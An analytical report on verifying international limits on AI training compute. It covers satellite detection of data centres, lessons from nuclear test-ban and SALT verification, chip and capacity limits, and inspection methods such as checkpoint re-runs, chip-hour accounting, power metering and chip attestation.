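At the largest sites, an upper limit of this kind does little to show whether a training run crossed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Stargate Abilene at the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days at 40 per cent utilisation. A rival that watched the site for a month would only confirm what it already knew, that a reportable run was possible. Remote observation can rule out a reportable run only if the site is small or the threshold is much higher.

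### Finding undeclared sites

To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, a developer needs about 32,000 H100s and 45 MW of power. A site of that size normally needs large cooling equipment, which is hard to hide, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to conceal them. Data centres above that size often have cooling towers that are unusual for buildings with their footprint. A data centre of around 1 MW uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

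A 10 MW site with about 7,000 H100s would take 13 months to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The sites that are hardest to see are therefore too small to complete such a run quickly on their own, at least with H100-class chips.

But the evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from one image-recognition program by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms. If such software wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million large buildings, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to investigate.

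Koopmanschap and Barten add that they cannot rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively conceals them. The 32,000-chip cluster falls within this range. Satellite searches can therefore make a secret run riskier, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that there is no such run.

Analysts often start from a tip. After news reports placed Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at another Amazon site. It also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while studying one of Meta's. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, analysts probably could not reliably identify even very large data centres without already knowing where to look.

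Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The project concentrates on large data centres and on the United States, and it leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, so the missing sites are not necessarily secret. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more, but there is no public evidence of how much more.

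### Contradicting a site declaration

Checking a declared site is easier than finding an unknown one. In April 2025, the data-centre company Khazna announced that the steel structures at its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image taken on 3 April, less than three weeks before the announcement, showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", so even this simple claim needed an agreed definition.

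Images can also show that a site has more equipment than its operator is allowed. At the first Colossus site, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from October showed 12, within the limit of 15 permanent turbines approved in July.

In the reference case, a declaration of 30,000 H100s at a site implies about 42 MW of IT power. If the cooling equipment could support 100 MW, the gap would exceed the factor of two that Epoch AI considers possible from product specifications. The other state would have good grounds to ask for an explanation, which could be innocent, such as a planned expansion.

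The same images would not reveal a false FLOP figure. Suppose the developer declared a run of 120 days but continued it for another 60. The cooling fans would keep turning, as they would if the developer had finished training and started serving customers.

### Several sites, many users

These calculations assume that one site does all the training. If a developer divided a run among three 20 MW sites, each would perform 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and together they would perform 1.3 × 10^26. An analyst who assessed each site separately would conclude that none had passed the threshold. Seeing a cable between two sites would not show that they were training the same model, because every data centre has network connections.

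Koopmanschap and Barten expect thresholds to become harder to enforce as developers adopt training methods that need less communication between chips. To be safe, the analyst could add up the capacity of every site that might take part, but the limit then quickly becomes meaningless. The 96 data centres in Epoch AI's database have a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. At 1.4 kW per H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, they could together perform 10^26 FLOP in about six and a half hours. Nobody is likely to train one model on all of them, but the images don't show which ones are working together.

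Data centres that serve many kinds of customer cause a similar problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centres from others. Cooling equipment provides some clues, however. At Horinger, Epoch AI found that only two of the three zones had the cooling capacity typical of AI work. This kind of evidence may help to distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers, but not training from inference.

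A site's user may be in another country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many systems are available remotely, for example through cloud services, so their location does not necessarily determine who uses them. Epoch AI's profile of the Omaha site names Google DeepMind as a user but marks this as speculative. If a cloud company reassigned 30,000 chips from one customer's chatbot to another customer's training run, the site could look the same from above, and a rival state would need the operator's records to discover the change.

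## Limiting chips or computing capacity instead of training compute

Outside observers can estimate how many chips a site could run far more accurately than how much training it has done. Negotiators could keep the limit on training compute and develop better ways to measure it, or they could limit chips or computing capacity instead. American and Soviet negotiators tried both approaches in the 1970s. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the explosive yield of underground nuclear tests, which monitors had to infer from seismic waves recorded far away. The SALT agreements limited missile launchers, which satellites could photograph, although the warheads would cause the destruction in a war.

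Daley draws lessons about method from such precedents, but not about strategy, because some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting their own vulnerability, and AI rivals may not accept theirs.

### A limit on explosive yield

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the American weapons programme probably influenced this limit more than seismology did. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Kissinger then raised the offer because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits.

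Monitors estimated a test's yield in two steps. They first calculated its magnitude from the seismic waves that reached stations around the world, mainly P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth. They then converted magnitude into yield with a formula fitted to earlier tests of known yield. For large explosions at the Nevada test site, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula as

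log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95.

Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so an error of only 0.1 changes the estimated yield by about a third.

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size had a higher magnitude there. Analysts had to subtract a correction for this difference from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2, the estimated yield depended heavily on the correction.

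| Correction | Magnitude used | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the US government's value from 1977 | 6.0 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, the value Evernden and Marsh support | 5.75 | 173 kilotons |

American scientists had seen the problem on their own territory. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

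When the two states began observing the treaty in 1976, US Air Force monitors reported Soviet tests well above the limit, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977, the monitors' scientific panel agreed that a correction was needed but recommended only about half the value that the seismic data suggested, so as not to risk underestimating Soviet tests. That made legal tests near the limit more likely to look like violations. Between 1981 and 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

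Critics of the treaty thought even the small correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted it to avoid confronting Moscow, and that the pattern of Soviet tests strongly suggested real violations. The physical evidence better supported a larger correction. Evernden and Marsh arrived at about 0.45 from surface waves and again from the travel times of P waves. Even with that correction, five large Soviet tests came out at roughly 155 to 195 kilotons. They did not consider this proof of cheating, because small errors in the formula or differences in the rock could explain it.

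### Random error and bias

American officials described the seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring above 600. A government planning to cheat could therefore not count on the error making its test look smaller.

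This reassurance is weaker for training compute, because a developer knows its own utilisation and number format, and so knows whether an outsider's estimate is likely to be too high or too low. If monitors assume 40 per cent utilisation and the developer achieves 55 per cent, they will estimate a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at about 9.5 × 10^25.

Combining independent measurements reduces random error. If each seismic method is accurate to within a factor of two, combining two methods reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. But averaging cannot remove a bias that affects all the methods, so monitors need to calibrate them against an explosion of known yield.

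The test ban treaty required each side, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests for each geologically distinct testing area. But the US Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. So the exchange that would have reduced those doubts did not happen until June 1988.

### Measuring at the test site

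President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with CORRTEX, a measurement made at the test site. Technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The explosion's shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the yield. US officials predicted that the method would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. But for a test of about 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance between the explosion and the crushed end of the cable by one metre changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

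The two states tried the method together in 1988. CORRTEX measured the yield of the Nevada test at about 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. The chief American negotiator said the yield was clearly below the limit and neither side had a problem with it. For the Soviet test that September, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site results.

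The joint experiment was useful mainly because it let both sides compare their methods on the same explosions. In February 1990, the Bush administration's first report on Soviet compliance omitted the earlier charge of "likely" violations, and the Senate approved the treaty in September. Van der Vink and Paine, who are sharply critical of the Reagan and Bush administrations, argue that calibrated seismic stations inside the Soviet Union would have been about as accurate as CORRTEX. They also point out that CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because someone has to install the cable beforehand.

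An agreement on training compute would face similar problems. Monitors would estimate compute from chip hours or power use, and they would have to assume a utilisation rate, much as test monitors had to correct for geology. If they assumed 60 per cent utilisation to be safe, a run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent would appear to be 1.05 × 10^26, and an honest developer would appear to have cheated. The two states could calibrate their estimates by observing a short training run together on each common type of chip. They would have to repeat this regularly, because software can change a chip's utilisation, while the rock under a test site stays the same.

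The treaty also tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because weapon designers could not predict yields exactly. A similar allowance would suit training runs that end slightly above their declared range.

### Counting launchers instead of warheads

The first SALT agreement, in 1972, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers, heavy bombers and certain air-launched missiles, and this limit was to fall to 2,250 in 1981. Neither state ratified SALT II, but both honoured it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

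Missile silos are large and stay in one place, which makes them easy to count from above. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by The American Presidency Project, allowed each state to check compliance with its own satellites and other national technical means. It prohibited the other state from interfering with them or deliberately hiding what they were meant to detect.

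Satellites could not look inside a closed silo, however, and many missiles carried several warheads that could each hit a different target. SALT II had lower limits for launchers of these missiles, so the negotiators needed a way to identify them. They agreed on counting rules, which appear beside the treaty in the National Academies' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*:

- If a state had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, apart from those used for tests and training.
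- Every intercontinental missile launcher in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, counted as one.
- Newly built or converted launchers for multiple-warhead missiles had to look different from other launchers.

These rules could overcount, because a launcher holding a single-warhead missile might still count against the lower limit. Both governments accepted this because they could observe test flights but not the contents of silos.

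SALT II also limited how far each side could improve the launchers and missiles it was allowed to keep. Neither side could enlarge a silo by more than 32 per cent, or put more warheads on an existing type of missile than it had already tested on that type. Without these rules, each side could have made its force more powerful without adding launchers.

Even limits on visible objects needed definitions. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists Soviet construction of launch-control silos among the alleged breaches of the 1972 freeze. Satellite images could show a new silo, but the two governments still had to agree on whether it was a launcher.

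### Ways to limit computing capacity

A limit on the number of AI chips is the closest equivalent to a limit on launchers. Inspectors can count chips without knowing anything about the models that run on them. But a limit of 10,000 chips allows 3.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s with A100s and 9.9 × 10^18 with H100s, so a state could triple its capacity by replacing old chips with newer ones.

H100-equivalents adjust for this. Each chip counts according to its peak speed divided by the H100's:

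H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak speed per chip ÷ peak speed of an H100.

An A100 counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents, so a limit of 16 allows up to 50 A100s. The measure excludes the speed of connections between chips, so Nvidia's H800 counts as a full H100 even though its slower connections make it less useful in a large cluster.

A FLOP/s limit applies to the combined peak speed of the chips. The definition again has to specify the number format, because 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit format but half as many in 8-bit.

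President Biden's Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, included a rule of this kind. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order required reports on clusters that had both computing capacity above 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. The networking condition excluded clusters whose connections were too slow for ordinary large-scale training.

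*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement that would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to far more than the leading laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would limit processing speed, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by Aguirre.

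If each of these is a limit on a single cluster, the time the cluster would need to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation follows directly. At 10^20 FLOP/s it is

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

At 10^17 FLOP/s it is

10^26 ÷ (10^17 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 79 years.

| Rule | Capacity limit | Approximate H100s, 16-bit | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
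|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, report | 10^20 FLOP/s and 100 Gbit/s | 101,000 | 29 days |
| Aguirre, ban | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,100 | 290 days |
| Aguirre, licence | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,010 | 8 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 10^17 FLOP/s | 101 | 79 years |
| Scher and colleagues, monitored facility | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 500 years |

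Miotti and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP, as would Aguirre. A cluster at Aguirre's capacity limit could break that ban in 290 days, while one at Miotti and colleagues' limit would need almost eight years. In Miotti and colleagues' plan, the capacity limit would therefore do more than the ban to prevent runs of that size.

### The case for limiting capacity

A capacity limit restricts how quickly a state could break an agreement. If a treaty limits only training compute, a state can comply for years while it builds enormous clusters, then pass the threshold within days of deciding to. If the treaty limited each cluster to 10^19 FLOP/s, passing the same threshold would take most of a year, unless the state joined clusters together. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan, which leaves existing chips in place, might give other states little time to react. They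 estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

Limits on capacity also depend less on developers' reports than limits on training compute do. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Under a capacity limit, an inspector who counts 12,000 H100s at a site allowed 10,000 has found a violation, whatever the developer's logs contain.

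### What a capacity limit gets wrong

The number of chips at a site shows what the site could do, most of which is lawful. Daley cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos, which have one purpose, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but like a fermenter it has several uses, and it may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes in the same week.

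Requiring the owner of a large cluster only to register it would impose a small burden, but banning such clusters would impose a far larger one. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has capacity equal to about a million H100s, ten times Aguirre's upper limit. Under a ban, the owner might have to divide it into ten separate clusters, even if the owner never trained a model there.

SALT II suggests a partial remedy. The Soviet Union had to modify 31 aircraft it used as tankers so that American observers could see they couldn't serve as heavy bombers. Similarly, an AI treaty could exempt a site that only answers customers' questions if the operator gave it connections too slow for large-scale training. Inspectors would have to check the cables from inside the site, and the exemption would last only until developers learned to train over slower connections.

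As chips improve, a limit on the number of chips allows more computation. A limit in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents holds computation steady, but a cluster at the limit needs less power and becomes harder to detect. At the present efficiency of Google's Omaha site, a cluster of 10^19 FLOP/s needs about 12 MW, just above the 10 MW at which satellites reliably find data centres that nobody is hiding. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Omaha in late 2028, the same cluster would need about 4.4 MW and could easily escape notice.

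Better algorithms also reduce the size of cluster that needs monitoring. Scher and colleagues assume that this size falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to 0.6 after three years, which is less than one H100. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict AI research as well as hardware.

Many small clusters can also do the work of a large one. Reaching 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, takes about 325 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. These chips would cost about $10 million and could be split among 21 clusters of no more than 16 chips, each legal without monitoring. Slow connections between the clusters would waste some of that capacity today, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect better hardware and training methods to make consumer graphics cards usable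 as well.

### Using capacity to choose which sites to check

These objections are strongest against a capacity limit that replaces the limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten use capacity more narrowly, to determine which sites to control. Any site with enough computing capacity to break the agreement must be under a control regime, while smaller sites are exempt. Inspectors then check what the chips at the controlled sites are doing.

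For the reference case, the parties could work out the cut-off from the threshold. If the longest run they want to catch lasts 180 days at 60 per cent utilisation, the smallest site that could complete it alone has

10^26 ÷ (1.56 × 10^7 s × 0.6) ≈ 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s,

or about 11,000 H100s. Each state would register every site above 10^19 FLOP/s, and developers would still declare training runs by their FLOP. A busy inference site would appear on the register but owe no declaration.

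A much lower cut-off would make the register hard to manage. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is enough for about 100 H100s. These counts include data centres with no AI chips, and operators have built many more since. Still, registration at 10^17 FLOP/s could require governments to check tens of thousands of sites, some of them small enough to fit in a 12-metre shipping container without distinctive cooling equipment.

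The register would also need a rule for groups of sites. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, a companion to the test ban, limited each explosion in a group to 150 kilotons and the whole group to 1,500. An AI agreement could likewise require an owner to register all its sites above 10^18 FLOP/s if together they exceed 10^19. Eleven owners with one site each, all just below 10^18, could still complete a reportable run in 180 days at 60 per cent utilisation without registering anything. Failing to declare that run would break the agreement, but only because the duty to declare depends on the model's total training compute, wherever the training takes place.

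## Checking declarations with records, hardware and inspection

Once both states have registered their large sites, inspectors know where to look, but they still have to find out whether a declared FLOP figure is accurate and whether the registered chips also did undeclared work.

Suppose a laboratory declares a training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 per cent below the reference case's threshold of 10^26. It has to declare the run because the 30 per cent margin for plans raises the upper estimate to 1.04 × 10^26. The declaration lists 30,000 H100s running for 78 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and a model with 400 billion active parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens. The other state worries that the true total was more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP higher, which would put it above the threshold.

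### Comparing estimates

The easiest check compares two estimates made from figures the developer has to supply anyway. The run's 56 million chip-hours give 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP at the declared utilisation, and its parameters and tokens give 7.9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues suggest a third estimate based on the energy used in training, which the EU AI Act already requires developers to document. At 1.4 kW per chip, the run should use about 79 gigawatt-hours. A meter reading close to that would support the chip-hours figure. But the inspector still needs a utilisation figure to convert chip-hours into FLOP, and a false one would distort the hardware-based and energy-based estimates equally.

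Honest estimates of training compute can differ by up to a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That test would catch gross misreporting, but it is too loose for a treaty. A developer whose chip records indicated 7 × 10^26 FLOP could report an estimate of 8 × 10^25 FLOP based on the model's architecture and still pass.

A gap between declared and estimated compute is informative only if honest developers rarely produce one as large. With agreed counting conventions, honest estimates should differ by much less than a factor of two. A gap above 1.3-fold could then justify written questions, and a gap above twofold could justify an inspection. These cut-offs are a judgement, and the parties should test them on completed runs before using them.

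Erben and colleagues also propose estimating a model's training compute from its test results. The method requires no access to technical secrets, but post-training and better algorithms can each change the estimate several-fold. It might expose a developer that declared 10^24 FLOP for one of the world's strongest models, but it could not distinguish 8 × 10^25 FLOP from 10^26.

### Billing and workload records

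If the laboratory rents its chips, the cloud company has its own record of how many the laboratory used, of what type and for how long. Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and puts these records in the first group.

For the declared run, the records would confirm 56 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP in that time in 16-bit format, or 4.0 × 10^26 in 8-bit. At 60 per cent of the 16-bit peak, the top of the usual range, they would perform 1.2 × 10^26. The run was below the threshold only if utilisation averaged less than 50 per cent of the 16-bit peak, which a bill does not show. Erben and colleagues find that even detailed data on traffic between chips gives only an upper limit on the size of a customer's training run.

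Cloud companies can also estimate what kind of work a customer is doing. Ansari cites software that used signals such as power and network use to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. If ten of 1,000 large jobs were undeclared training runs, software with that accuracy would flag nine or ten of them, but it would also wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. It would be less accurate if a customer disguised the work.

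A cloud company's records are the strongest evidence when the company has no stake in the declaration. If it also built the model, inspectors are only checking the firm's declaration against its own records. EU regulators face a further difficulty because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues consider a voluntary scheme in which developers request the records as proof of compliance.

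### Re-running samples of the training

An inspector can test the declared training more directly by repeating part of it. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. If the inspector starts from one checkpoint and repeats the recorded steps with the same data and software, the result should match the next checkpoint. Tiny differences are normal because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the parties need to agree on a tolerance.

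Ansari summarises a 2023 proposal by Shavit in which software on the chips saves checkpoints and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer hands over the hashes during the run, so it can't falsify the record later. Inspectors choose samples and re-run them on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

Suppose the laboratory saves a checkpoint about every two hours, which divides the run into 1,000 segments. If it falsified 10 per cent of them to conceal extra training, an inspector who re-ran 30 at random would find at least one false segment with probability

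1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 per cent.

If it falsified only 1 per cent, the probability would fall to 26 per cent, and the inspector would need about 300 samples to reach 95 per cent.

Re-running 30 segments takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about five weeks on 2,000 H100s. If checkpoints were ten times as frequent, re-running 30 segments would take three and a half days, but the developer would have to store ten times as much data.

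A successful re-run is the best evidence available that the recorded training produced the model. It also supports the architecture-based count, because the inspector has seen the parameters, tokens and number of steps. But it does not cover the computation that produced the starting parameters or the synthetic data, unless the developer recorded that computation too. Developers might also design code or data to fool a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues list tests for this among the main open research problems.

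Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace re-running the training and reveal less about the model. Shavit judged them too inefficient for large training runs, and Ansari rates proof of training as still needing research and development.

Engineers have begun to build the equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot in which the firm is preparing to repeat computations recorded from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The post also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on H100 servers and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo has an interest in the field's growth, and it gives no error rates for either project.

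### Accounting for every chip-hour

Even a perfect re-run would not show what the site's other chips were doing, so inspectors also need a complete account of the site's chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that operators keep a register of chip activity, let inspectors verify the entries, and then show that the hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

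Suppose the declared run used part of a site with 100,000 H100s, which together had 187 million chip-hours over the 78 days.

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 56 |
| Answering customers' questions | 110 |
| Repairs and idle time | 14 |
| Unexplained | 7 |

At 60 per cent of 16-bit peak speed, a separate run of 10^26 FLOP would take 47 million chip-hours, far more than the 7 million unexplained hours. Pushing the declared model over the threshold would take only another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 9.4 million hours, and the unexplained hours fall narrowly short of that too. But the laboratory would have had enough hours if just 3 per cent of those listed under customers' questions had gone to training, or if the hidden work had used 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve the hours required.

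The inspector therefore has to verify the inference entries almost as carefully as the training entries. The inspector can re-run the declared model on a random sample of the recorded questions and compare its answers with the recorded ones, or examine the data passing between the chips. Each time chips jointly update a model with 400 billion parameters, they may need to exchange hundreds of gigabytes, whereas a written answer is only a few kilobytes.

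Scher and Thiergart would use this difference to prevent hidden training. For example, an operator could connect chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and outside links only fast enough for text. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. Like other limits on connections, it would become less effective as training methods improved, and it would still allow reinforcement-learning rollouts, which need little communication.

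Network taps, which copy data as it passes through a cable, would record traffic instead of limiting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves a cluster, as raw evidence of how the operator used it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) combines taps with random sampling from records that the operator has already committed to, and aims for equipment that operators could quickly fit to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still have to develop suitable taps and a way to show that the traffic matches the declared work and nothing else.

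### How much work a power meter can miss

A power meter outside the chips is harder for an operator to manipulate than software on them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much computation an operator could hide from such a meter, assuming that the meter was perfect and that the declared work took place.

The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the number format, the values involved, where the chip stores them and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on hidden work. The energy budget allows at most

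hidden operations = (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

If a declared operation can use anywhere from 1 to 1.5 picojoules and a hidden one as little as 0.5, the operator can hide one operation for every declared one, even before it saves energy on overheads such as cooling. The hidden work also has to fit into the time left over. An operator whose declared 16-bit work keeps its chips busy half the time could use the other half for 8-bit work at twice the speed, and so hide as many operations as the chips could perform in 16-bit format over the whole period.

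Kimpson and colleagues measured A100 chips and expressed the results as a share of the chips' maximum speed in the declared format. The last column applies these shares to the example run, whose chips could have performed 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP. This is only an illustration, since the experiment did not use a large H100 cluster.

| Inspector's evidence | Hidden work, as a share of capacity | Declared plus hidden work in the example (FLOP) |
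|---|---|---|
| Power meter, worst-case bound | 1.16 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Power meter, demonstrated method of hiding | At least 0.41 | At least 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Power meter with the most access considered | 0.059 | 9.2 × 10^25 |

With only a power meter, the inspector could not rule out a total three times the threshold. The worst-case bound may overstate the problem, because it assumes that every quantity takes the value most favourable to a cheat, and a real workload may not be able to achieve all those values at once. The middle row is harder to dismiss because the researchers found a schedule that worked. The lowest figure would keep the example below the threshold, but the inspector would need further powers, such as re-running the declared work under observed operating conditions. Power measurement is therefore useful alongside re-running, but it is a poor substitute.

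### Tracking chips and customers

An account of declared sites does not cover chips that someone else owns. A chip register would give each AI chip an identity and record its movements from the factory to the scrapyard. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could track new chips effectively because only a few companies supply the essential parts. For example, three firms make the fast memory the chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines.

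Existing chips are the weak point. Epoch AI had linked most of them to an owner but only about 15 per cent to a particular facility, so states would have to declare the rest when they joined an agreement. Inspectors can check these declarations by sampling. If 1 per cent of the chips listed at a site were missing, checking 300 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

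Between inspections, a chip could show roughly where it is by replying to coded messages from servers at known locations. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the reply only shows where the chip's secret key is, so someone who extracted the key could reply from elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, study checks on chips' location, users and uses that could be ready in about a year. They focus on American export controls but expect the methods to help with international agreements too.

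Customer identification covers chips that people rent. Cloud companies would verify who owns and controls a large customer and what the customer wants the chips for, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. In one proposal Ansari describes, each company would also add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a compute threshold. A customer could stay below the warning level at each company by splitting its computing among several, so for the reference case the companies would have to report their totals to the secretariat, which could add them up by customer.

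### Chips that report on themselves

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about the software it is running. Nvidia's H100 has a secret key fused into it at manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries Nvidia's signature, and it can then produce a signed report. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the report came from a genuine chip and that nobody altered the report. Companies already use attestation to protect customers' data on shared machines.

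Under a treaty, the chips would have to sign a count of the operations they performed for each training run. H100s do have counters for operations, memory use and power, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through software. Ansari therefore says secure metering still needs research and development. He also cites earlier work which found that Nvidia's attestation system could not yet cover many chips working together, which would exclude any large training run. According to that work, the next generation of chips was expected to support this, so newer hardware may have reduced the problem.

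A treaty could not rely on secure metering soon. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a faster route, which places a separate secure processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. They thought that developers could design and test one version in less than two years, and that operators could then add it to existing chips.

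Two rival states would also have to trust each other's chip manufacturers. China would rely on keys that an American company had put into the chips, and the United States would have the same concern about Chinese chips. Ansari considers a flaw inserted during design or manufacturing a more serious threat than tampering with finished chips, because even a powerful state could not physically alter thousands of them one by one. He recommends that rival states use hardware that shows evidence of tampering, like the seals on nuclear material, since perfectly tamper-proof hardware is not achievable.

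### People who know

A secret training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them could report it. If 200 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. With 20 people it would be 18 per cent. Large projects are therefore harder to keep secret, although real decisions are not independent, because colleagues share loyalties and fears.

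EU whistleblower law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. It would do little to protect an engineer who told a foreign-staffed secretariat about a government project, since her own government might treat the report as espionage. The two states would have to make such reports legal, limit them to suspected violations and keep them confidential. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six largely independent layers of verification, and consider both relatively simple to set up. How well they would work depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence of compliance.

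### How far the evidence goes

For the declared run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the methods give the following results.

| Evidence | Result | Type of result | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figures | Two estimates agree at about 8 × 10^25 | Consistency only | Usable now |
| Electricity meter | About 56 million chip-hours | Supports the declared hours | Usable now as a rough check |
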